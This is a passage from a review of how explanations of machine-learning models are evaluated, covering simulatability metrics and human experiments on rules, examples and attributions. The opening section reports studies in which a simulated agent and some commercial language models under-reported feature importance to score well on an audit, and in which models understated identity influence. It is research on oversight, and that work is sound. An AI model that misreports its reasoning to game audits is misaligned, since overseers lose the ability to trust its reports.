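The last term is sampling noise, which adds a penalty even when a rating is accurate. Suppose a part changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three replacements. The accurate rating, 0.5, receives an average penalty of 0.083 whenever the auditor checks it. There is no penalty for a rating of 0, because the auditor never checks it.

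Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that chose its ratings to get the best score. When the chance of a check rose with the rating, the agent rated 63.1% of the parts truthfully and the rest at zero. When it got a bonus for each checked part it had reported as important, it overrated irrelevant parts instead. When the checks did not depend on the ratings, it rated every part truthfully. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen regardless of their ratings restored about 98% of truthful ratings.

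The 10% figure will not suit every task. By the paper's formula, if every part changed the answer half the time and the auditor replaced each part three times, more than 25% of the checks would have to be independent of the ratings for honest ratings to do better than rating every part zero. More replacements per part would reduce the noise and so lower that share.

Real language models respond less consistently. Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a choice of reports. When the models could see the expected reward for each report, they almost always chose to under-report if the checks followed the ratings, and to report truthfully if they did not. When they had only a description of the audit, they adapted much less. The study gives little evidence that current models under-report strategically unless they are shown the payoffs. But on questions about social bias, the models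 often underrated the influence of identity, such as race or gender, without being told to, and an auditor who checked only the reasons a model gave would miss these cases.

### How much of the score comes from the reader

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a reader, either a person or a language model, makes the predictions. The same explanation can score differently with different readers. When Kim and colleagues replaced their reader with a smaller model, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28. FAX still came first, but its lead over the dashboard shrank from 0.26 to 0.11.

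A capable reader can also do well without learning anything about the model. Kim and colleagues ran a second test on three familiar tabular datasets, including COMPAS, in which random explanations would score 0.5. A language model that wrote explanations without any access to the classifiers scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70. They then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, so that common sense would help less. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures).

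Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found the same problem with text classifiers. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant a reader who always gave the correct label would match it only 50% of the time. Yet readers who saw only the task and the names of the classes matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes there. Attributions, written reasons and lists of related concepts did little to raise the match rate.

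When the class names are hidden, an explanation can score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues renamed the classes "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on, then added a fake explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for. It beat every real concept-based explanation they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a fake explanation as a control, along with several readers and many cases that the classifier gets wrong. Their readers were language models with at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

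Another useful control is an explanation from a different model. In Hong and Roth's experiment, reasoning written by a Llama model improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the question rather than about Llama.

Mayne and colleagues found clearer evidence that explanations contain information about the model itself. They had 18 language models answer questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted how the first models would answer similar cases that differed in at most two features. The explanations improved these predictions, with a normalised gain of between 11% and 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even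 when those models were stronger.

Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

The choice of test cases also affects what the score measures. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that explains, by comparing weights, why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. This explanation doesn't help a reader predict whether the model will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that depends on the model's estimate for the dollar bill. Test cases that change only one feature are too close to the original input to show whether the explanation captures how features combine. A language model's answer may also vary between runs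 on the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a single run is weak evidence that a prediction was right or wrong.

An explanation with a low score may still be faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour by language models, sampling 30 answers to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of the 30 answers, but in only one after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A reader model had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal states, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the reader model's predictions.

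The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's outputs for causal statements. They found a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour, so the reader had to guess the connection. An accurate description of a model's internal state can therefore score zero because it leaves out the causal claim that the reader needs. Before rejecting an explanation for a low score, someone should check its own claim directly with the test for that kind of explanation.

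## Designing a test of whether people understand the model

How well a language model predicts another model's outputs from an explanation may differ from how well people can use that explanation. People forget what they have read, lose patience and bring different knowledge, so researchers need to test people to show that an explanation helps them understand a model better. Small design choices can determine the result of such a test.

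### Choosing what to measure

The task should resemble how people will use the explanation. Forward simulation suits a loan officer who has to anticipate the model's decisions, while counterfactual simulation is better for Carla, who wants to know what would get her approved. The table lists the usual measures.

| Measure | Question about the loan model | How the result can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
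| Forward simulation | Will the model approve this applicant? | People may give the decision they think is right |
| Counterfactual simulation | Would it still approve Ana if her debt were high? | If most changes make no difference, "yes" is usually correct |
| Naming the decisive factor | Which features does the model use? | People can name features without knowing how they combine |
| Time | How long does an answer take? | A fast answer may be a careless one |
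| Self-report | Do you understand how the model decides? | People may think they understand more than they do |

Response time is most useful when two explanations lead to equally accurate answers. If people do as well with Ana's rule as with her Shapley values but take twice as long with the Shapley values, the rule is easier to use.

Rong and colleagues describe other tasks, such as predicting when the model will be wrong, which suits people whose job is to catch its mistakes. The choice of task can change the conclusion. In one experiment they cite, by Arora and colleagues, asking people to edit an input until the output changed revealed differences that forward simulation had not shown. In another, Buçinca and colleagues found that people trusted different explanations when predicting a system's outputs than when making decisions with its help. A good score on a simulation test therefore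 doesn't establish that people will make better decisions.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to an edited version. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the edit changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it overturned an assumption in the question. If people nearly always predict correctly without an explanation, adding one can't improve their accuracy much. A small pilot study will show whether the questions are too easy or too hard.

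### Participants, control groups and sample size

Participants should know about as much as the people who will use the explanations. Rong and colleagues warn against using only computer science students to test explanations meant for bank customers, because the students may already know how such explanations work. Experts are harder to find, and studies of them often have only five to ten participants.

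The experiment also needs a control group that sees the same cases and predictions without explanations. Without this group, the experiment can rank the explanations but can't show whether any of them helps. For example-based explanations, the control group should see the same number of cases as the other groups, but chosen at random, so that any difference comes from how the method selects cases. Random rules or scores serve the same purpose for rule-based explanations and feature attributions.

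Alternatively, researchers can show every participant all the types of explanation. This takes fewer people, because each person's scores can be compared across types, but what they learn from one explanation may help them with the next. Researchers therefore vary the order between participants.

The number of people needed depends on how much their scores vary and on the smallest gain worth detecting. For two separate groups, a common approximation is

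people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

Suppose the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely they vary) is 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between the groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 16 people per group. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 63 per group. Luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 8 points for someone who answers 32 questions and has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Asking each person more questions reduces the variation due to luck, but not the differences in ability between people.

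Rong and colleagues also recommend registering the hypotheses, measures and sample size before collecting data. Otherwise researchers can try several analyses and report the one that favours their method.

### Four ways to score well without understanding

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed simulation tests that guard against four errors.

An explanation shown beside a test case can reveal the prediction that participants are asked to make. LIME's output, for example, includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases the explanations covered. In their own forward test, participants study explanations of some cases and predict the model's output for others. In their counterfactual test, participants see an explanation for the original input and predict the model's output for an edited version.

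People also learn from examples that come with no explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore measure participants' accuracy after they have seen examples without explanations, and again after they have seen the same examples with explanations. They credit the explanations only with the increase in accuracy.

Participants can often predict a model's output by working out the correct answer, even if they don't understand the model. One of Hase and Bansal's models labelled film reviews as positive or negative with about 81% accuracy, so a participant who judged every review correctly would match about 81% of its outputs on ordinary reviews. Like Poché and colleagues, Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the model was right on only half of them, which lowers the score from this strategy to 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit left the prediction unchanged half the time, so always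 answering "no change" also scores 50%. However, participants see far more of the model's errors than they would in ordinary use, so their scores do not show how well they would predict its outputs there.

Letting people skip cases favours narrow explanations. Someone who used Ana's rule only for the two applicants it covers would be right both times, and the rule would look perfect even though it leaves out most of the model's behaviour. Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case. Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people, but their test was small, did not require an answer for every case, and did not balance correct and incorrect predictions.

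### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten students took a second test with different data and a different method, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Half the test material came from film reviews and half from records of people's jobs, education and similar details, which a model used to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

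The experiment compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, a decision-boundary method, a prototype method, and a composite of the other four. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction changes and shows the model's score after each step. The prototype method uses a network that gives each input the class of the most similar stored case, and shows that case along with scores for the features behind the match.

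In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while answering. In the counterfactual test, students saw each input with its correct label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

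The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The review and income columns combine both tests, and the columns for the two tests combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
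| Prototypes | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points (p = .014), and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = .032). The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the explanations made no difference. None of the other changes, including those for Anchors and the composite, was statistically significant.

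One film review shows why a rule may not help in a counterfactual test. The model labelled the review positive, and the anchor for that prediction was the single word "bittersweet". In the edited version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and there were two other changes. The model labelled this version negative. The anchor applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no information about the new version. LIME was no better, because it gave tiny weights to all five words it listed. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after students had seen an explanation. A method such as LORE, which also provides contrasting rules, might have done better, but the experiment didn't include one.

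Prototypes helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, so the forward test partly measures memory.

### How strong the two positive results are

The table contains twenty comparisons. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least two significant results would still be about 26%. This figure is only a rough guide, because each response counts once under its kind of data and once under its kind of test, so the comparisons aren't independent. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Even counting just the ten comparisons in one half of the table, p would have to be below .005, and neither of the two significant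 results meets that standard.

The intervals are also wide. On the income data, LIME's true effect could be a gain of anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, and that of Anchors could be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 14. The estimates for the two methods differ by about 6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12, so the experiment does not establish that LIME helped more than Anchors. It is more informative about large effects, since every interval for film reviews excludes a gain of more than 15 points.

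Most combinations of explanation method and data type had only a few participants, so one unusually able student could noticeably change a result. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by repeatedly resampling both the students and the test cases, but resampling tends to understate the uncertainty when there are so few students. Halving the margins of error would take about four times as much data, including more test cases, because everyone who worked with the same type of data saw the same cases.

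Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but seeing the material and attempting the same questions again could have helped students even without them. A control group that repeated both rounds without explanations would have measured the effect of repetition.

The result for prototypes is also harder to interpret because the prototype method explained a separate network with its own predictions, whereas LIME, Anchors and the decision-boundary method all explained the same network for each kind of data. On the income data, the prototype network was 81.9% accurate, compared with 83.5% for the network the other methods explained. Students got better at predicting the prototype network, but this doesn't show that prototypes would help anyone understand a model already in use. The prototype explanations also included feature scores, so the stored cases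 may not account for all of the improvement.

### When ratings and accuracy disagree

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, the composite received the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. As Hase and Bansal acknowledge, these results do not rule out a connection between ratings and accuracy, but they give no reason to use ratings in place of a test.

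Explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. When the 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look clearly successful. Some people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because the explanation contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

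Ratings can still show whether people find an explanation pleasant or tiring to read, and Rong and colleagues recommend collecting them alongside measures of performance. They also report a finding by Chromik and colleagues that people rated their understanding lower after having to apply it. Ratings of understanding should therefore be more realistic if people give them after the test.

### Replacing participants with models

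Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace human participants with a program trained on the information that participants would see, and measure how well it performs their task. If the program fails, there is little point in testing people, but even if it succeeds, people may still miss the patterns it used. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared this approach with an experiment on fraud detection, and neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. Agreement on a null result is weak evidence, though, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

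Language models need no such training. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five experiments that other researchers had run with people, then compared how the people and the models ranked the explanations. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across models.

That average is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five experiments compared only three conditions, and half of all possible rankings of three items correlate at least 0.5 with the correct one. The tasks also differed from the originals. In the experiment closest to forward simulation, people had learned to make predictions about blood alcohol, and were right 63.6% of the time with contrastive examples, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. The language models were given invented data instead, so that they could not rely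 on a formula they already knew. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human ranking exactly.

Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which a language model is sure to rank two explanations as people do:

| e₁ − e₂ | < | h₁ − h₂ |

Here h₁ and h₂ are people's average scores with each explanation, and e₁ and e₂ are the language model's errors in estimating those averages. Suppose people score 4 points higher with a rule than with an attribution. If the language model overestimates both scores by 10 points, it still ranks them correctly. If it gets the rule's score right but overestimates the attribution's by 6 points, it wrongly ranks the attribution higher. The method is therefore most dependable for large differences, which a small study with people could also detect.

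Running a language model more often does not make it more like a group of people. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 runs usually settle a model's ranking of the explanations, but that ranking can still differ from people's. Using several models may not provide independent opinions either, since three of the language models in Poché and colleagues' experiments gave the same prediction about 85% of the time. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), which studied simulated participants in vaccination trials, cites growing evidence that training models to be assistants makes their responses less varied than those of real people.

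Direct comparisons of language models with people on simulation tests are not encouraging either. On questions with two possible answers, a language model that predicted GPT-4's answers agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time. On a larger set of questions about several models, explanations raised one such judge's average accuracy by about 15 points and another's by about 30, far more than the 2 points for people. But these judges could decline to guess, so an explanation could raise their score just by making them answer more often. In the study by Mills and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted the models' answers better than people did on almost every topic, with or without explanations, so it had less room to improve when given them.

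Automated tests can also disagree. Hong and Roth repeated their comparison with a small model trained on the explanations. Step-by-step reasoning did better on this test too, but for attributions, the gains on the two tests were weakly or even negatively correlated.

Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to compare candidate explanations and then testing the most promising ones with people. When the candidates are similar, such as two wordings of the same rule, this first selection could discard the better one.

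## Rules against examples in experiments with people

Hase and Bansal tested both rules and prototypes, but they used each to explain a different network, so their results can't show which helps people more. A fair comparison needs a single model, explained to some people with rules and to others with examples. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues made this comparison with a fictitious program that advises people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose before a meal.

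### An adviser on insulin doses

The program recommends a higher or lower dose than usual. Each situation lists three of nine possible factors. Six of the nine affect the dose once they pass a threshold. For example, more than 17 minutes of planned exercise calls for a lower dose, and a temperature above 26 degrees calls for a higher one. The other three, which include mood, have no effect.

Both kinds of explanation contrast the advice with an alternative. One of the paper's sample rules begins "Currently the temperature is below 10 degrees and a lower insulin dose is advised", and ends with the normal dose the program would have advised above 30 degrees. The matching example-based explanation cites yesterday, when "it was 7 degrees and the same advice proved to be correct", and a day two months ago, when it was 31 degrees and a normal dose was correct. The experiment used different thresholds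 from those in these samples.

Van der Waa and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 45 people without diabetes who had to imagine they had it. In each experiment, about 15 people saw rules, 15 saw examples and 15 saw only the advice.

The first experiment tested understanding. In each of 18 situations, participants saw the program's advice and any explanation, then chose a dose. They were not told whether their choice was correct. They then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanation. For each one, they predicted the program's advice (a forward simulation test) and picked the factor they thought had decided it. Afterwards, they rated how well they understood the program.

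The second experiment tested participants' decisions. The program now had some wrong thresholds, ignoring heat up to 31 degrees instead of 26, so its advice was right only 66.7% of the time. In the 18 learning trials, participants found out after each choice whether it was correct. In the 30 test trials, they saw the advice and any explanation, and chose a dose without feedback.

Someone who knew both the program's threshold and the true one could tell when to overrule the advice. A rule gives the program's threshold, but a reader of examples has to infer it from cases on either side. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore expected rules to improve both understanding and decisions. They expected examples to be more persuasive, because each one reminds the reader of a case the program got right.

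| Measure | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation | Rules compared with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the decisive factor | Better (p < .001) | No clear difference (p = .796) | Rules better (p < .001) |
| Predicting the advice (p = .264 overall) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Rating of own understanding | Higher (p = .001) | No clear difference (p = .283) | No clear difference (p = .072) |
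| Following the advice | More often (p = .049) | More often (p < .001) | No clear difference (p = .068) |
| Correct decisions (p = .192 overall) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Rules helped people name the decisive factor, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict the advice. These results are compatible, because someone can remember that exercise matters but forget how many minutes of it would change the advice. With only two possible answers, people can also predict the advice correctly for the wrong reason.

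People who saw rules felt they understood the program better than people who saw no explanation. Across all participants, however, ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with correct predictions (r = −.007) and correlated only weakly, and not significantly, with naming the right factor (r = .19). Many participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that neither kind of explanation gives the reasoning behind the advice.

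### Small groups and an easy task

The task left little room for explanations to help. People who saw no explanation named the decisive factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing among three factors. They could often work out from common sense which factor should matter.

The groups were also small. By the usual approximation, 15 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit for predictions or decisions, or a moderate difference in persuasion between rules and examples.

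One of the published statistics must be a misprint. The paper gives the same test statistic, F(2, 42) = 14.816, and the same effect size, .414, for naming the factor and for predicting the advice. An F that large corresponds to a p-value of about .00001, but the paper reports .264 for predictions. If that p-value is right, as the paper's discussion assumes, F should be about 1.4 and the effect size about .06.

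The evidence that rules persuade people is fragile, and much weaker than the evidence that examples do. Van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rules group who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and they acknowledge that this affected the result. The p-value was .049, so a small change in the data could reverse the conclusion.

Following the advice more often can raise people's accuracy even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people accept advice 12 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 12 points in the two thirds of situations where the program is right and falls by 12 points in the other third, so their overall accuracy rises by 4 points. The groups with explanations made slightly more correct decisions, but the difference was not significant, and blind trust alone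 could have produced it.

Van der Waa and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves instead of generating them with a method such as Anchors or a search for similar cases. This let them make the rules and examples equally readable, and every rule was true of the program. But it also means that the experiments provide no evidence about the faithfulness of real methods.

Examples may also need more practice than rules. Van der Waa and colleagues note that inferring a threshold from cases takes time, and that more than 18 learning trials might have changed the results for examples. Knowledge of the subject could matter too, since real patients, who know how their own bodies respond to exercise, might read the same past cases differently. Ford and Keane (2022), who studied how such knowledge affected 96 people's understanding of example-based explanations, point out that very few experiments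 consider it.

### Judging the fat on a plate of food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide, with the help of a simulated AI, whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed plates of food. The AI was wrong on six of them. The example-based explanation showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar. The other explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for half of the plates.

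The ingredient list is only loosely a rule. Buçinca and colleagues call it deductive because the reader reasons from general facts about ingredients to this plate. But the list doesn't give each ingredient's fat content or the point at which the answer would change, so the reader has to supply both.

In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 different people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only the answer, and 18 worked without the AI.

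| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the AI's answer: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI's answer: share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding for oneself: share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding for oneself: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for oneself: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

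People preferred and trusted examples more when they had to predict the AI's answer, and ingredient lists more when they had to make the decision themselves. When the AI was wrong, however, people making decisions did better with examples, even though most preferred the lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical design and got the same main results.

They think the reason is mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, and participants rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. People making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. A long list may then make the AI look competent without anyone checking it. When the explanation shows similar plates, people can sometimes spot a mistake immediately. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue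 sauce, and the four plates it showed looked wrong beside the original.

A small follow-up gives some support to this account. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay attention, eight preferred the examples, as in the prediction experiment. But these were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, whereas the other participants worked online, so something other than attention may explain the difference. Many of the 11 also said that errors were easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when they saw examples.

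The advantage of examples depends on how often the AI is wrong. They raised people's accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when it was right, although the second difference could be due to chance. If both figures are right, examples improve decisions overall only when the AI is wrong more than one time in six. In this experiment it was wrong one time in four, and overall accuracy was about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredient lists. Anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%.

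Examples helped people reject bad advice about food, but in the insulin experiment they made people follow the advice more. In the food experiment, almost anyone could see that a plate of churros is not a plate of fries, so a bad example revealed the error. The insulin examples described days when the advice had been correct, and participants had no way to judge whether those days were relevant. Examples may therefore protect people from errors mainly when they can judge the similarity themselves.

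### Why a similar case can seem unfair

Someone refused a loan may care more about whether the model treated them fairly than about being able to predict its decisions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people to judge fictional decisions that had gone against someone, such as refusing a loan or cheap car insurance. In one, an insurer denies a driver called Sarah its lowest price and tells her about Claire, a past customer of similar age and driving habits who had an accident the following year.

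Binns and colleagues compared such cases with three other kinds of explanation. The one closest to a rule, which they call sensitivity, gave a change that would have altered the decision, such as an extra £2,000 of income. Another gave scores for the inputs, and the third gave statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

In one experiment, 65 people saw all four kinds of explanation for the same applicant. They rated the decision as less fair, and its factors as less appropriate, when the explanation was a similar case than when it was a sensitivity explanation. For loans, they also thought the applicant deserved the outcome less. But the differences mostly disappeared when 325 other people each saw only one kind of explanation, or none. Binns and colleagues think people usually receive one explanation at a time, in which case the choice might hardly matter. But someone who applies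 to several lenders could end up comparing different kinds of explanation.

Interviews with 19 people suggest a reason for the low ratings. One participant objected that a past employee's poor performance doesn't mean that a similar employee will do badly. The same objection applies to any prediction from past data, including one explained by a rule. The rule "High debt and no guarantor means decline" also bases Carla's prediction on what happened to other people, but it doesn't mention them. An explanation that cites a similar case may therefore seem less fair because it makes this more obvious, which isn't a fault in the explanation. The experiments don't show whether the participants' doubts were justified, because Binns and colleagues invented the explanations without a real model.

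In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 160 people and a real model that predicted rearrest from the COMPAS data. Their case-based explanations gave the number of people in the training data with identical features and the share of them who had reoffended. Participants again judged these explanations the least fair. Some said they learned little about how the model reached its prediction, and others said there were too few identical people to justify the prediction.

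The second complaint is about a real weakness. In 16% of test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. The model was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature from everyone in the data. The people identical to a defendant were therefore only a small part of the reason for the prediction.

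In *Position*, Dodge (2022) uses this problem to argue against explaining a model by similar cases unless the model works by comparing cases, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. The argument is a good one against explanations that imply such a comparison, but not against those that claim only that the model treats two people alike. Dodge also raises the practical objections that the training data may no longer be available and that showing someone's record may violate their privacy.

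His claim that people dislike example-based explanations is less convincing. He cites Binns and colleagues, whose result was about fairness and mostly disappeared when each person saw only one kind of explanation. He also cites the insulin experiments, in which rules did no better than examples at helping people predict the advice or make decisions.

### The case for cases

Other researchers have long favoured examples. Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and adapting their solutions, so the retrieved cases are the basis of its answer. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey built a program of this kind to predict blood alcohol levels. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (2003), they compared its cases with explanations by rules, and the cases scored significantly better.

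Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, however, say in *Cases are King* that the score was for how convincing people found the predictions, so it measures plausibility. The result fits the insulin experiment, where examples were, if anything, more persuasive than rules. It doesn't show that people understood the program better or could tell when it was wrong.

Gates and colleagues tested which way of presenting past cases people like best. Their program predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal limit for driving, and 89 people rated its explanations on a five-point scale. Some explanations showed only the most similar past case. Others added either a summary of the similarities or the most similar case with the opposite outcome.

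People rated every version favourably on average, but the contrastive example lowered the ratings. They rated a case with a table of similarities about 0.4 points higher than a pair of opposite cases as good information for assessing the program's decision. Adding a contrastive example also made the explanation less convincing than the similar case alone and reduced trust in the program.

Leaving out the contrastive example to get higher ratings could be a mistake. About half of the predictions in the experiment were wrong, and participants did not know which, so being less convinced was often the right response. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues in which contrastive examples had little effect overall but were useful to people who thought the recommendation was incorrect. Gates and colleagues collected only ratings, so they did not measure whether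 the contrastive example helped people find errors.

Ninety per cent of Gates and colleagues' participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most adults know something about the subject they were tested on. The researchers suggest that experts in a more complicated field might make better use of a contrastive example to work out where the decision changes.

Cunningham and Nugent (2009), who support case-based explanation, accept in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that users shown only the nearest case may not see why it is relevant. They recommend choosing cases for how well they explain. *Comparables XAI* (2026) keeps the example but adds the steps that lead from it to the case being explained, adjusting the output along the way. For instance, a reader could start with Carla, lower her debt, and see the prediction change from decline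 to approve. The example then gives some of the information a rule would, because the steps show the reader which difference matters.

### Rules and counterfactuals in newer experiments

More recent experiments tend to compare rules with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction. These resemble contrastive examples, but the altered case need not be real. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants used an AI's predictions to decide whether to accept loan applications. The explanations they saw included rules, counterfactuals and feature attributions. Rules received the highest ratings for satisfaction and simplicity, and people who saw them were the most confident in their decisions. But rules did not significantly improve those decisions, while counterfactual explanations were particularly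 effective at improving them.

As in the insulin experiment, people preferred or felt more sure of an explanation that did not measurably help them. The advantage of counterfactuals is harder to interpret, because counterfactuals also made people agree with the AI more often. If the AI is usually right, agreeing with it more often improves decisions even when people understand nothing new. Reporting results separately for right and wrong predictions, as Buçinca and colleagues did, would distinguish understanding from trust.

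In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants estimate both what a house is worth and what the AI will predict, so they can show that they know the AI's answer without accepting it. The experiment compares counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give an interval. An interval is much like a condition in a rule because it covers a range of cases rather than just one.

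## Rules and examples against feature attributions in experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues argue for rules they call anchors because a reader can check whether a new case meets a rule's conditions, while a feature attribution has no conditions to check. In one of their examples, LIME gives the word "not" a positive score in "This movie is not bad". A reader might then expect "not" to count in favour of other reviews, but in "not good" it counts against the review. The anchor for the first review requires both "not" and "bad", so a reader can see that it doesn't apply to "not good".

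Ribeiro and colleagues' test with 26 people supported the argument. People predicted a model's outputs on new cases with higher precision and less effort when they had anchors than when they had LIME's scores or no explanation. Precision here is the share of correct answers among the cases a person felt able to predict, so it favours narrow rules like Ana's, which are right about the few cases they cover. An earlier paper by Ribeiro and colleagues therefore lists coverage, or how often people think they can predict the model, as a separate measure.

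When Hase and Bansal made people answer every question, LIME produced a significant gain on tabular data and Anchors did not. This is compatible with the earlier result because the two tests measured different things. But both tests were small, and neither controlled for how closely the explanations matched the model.

### Trees and weights for wine and mushrooms

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules with linear weights in an online experiment with 340 people. One neural network classified wines as low or high quality, and another classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each using six features. To explain each network as a whole, the researchers trained a small decision tree and a linear model to imitate it. One group of participants saw the tree, another saw the weights, and a third saw one or the other at random in each trial.

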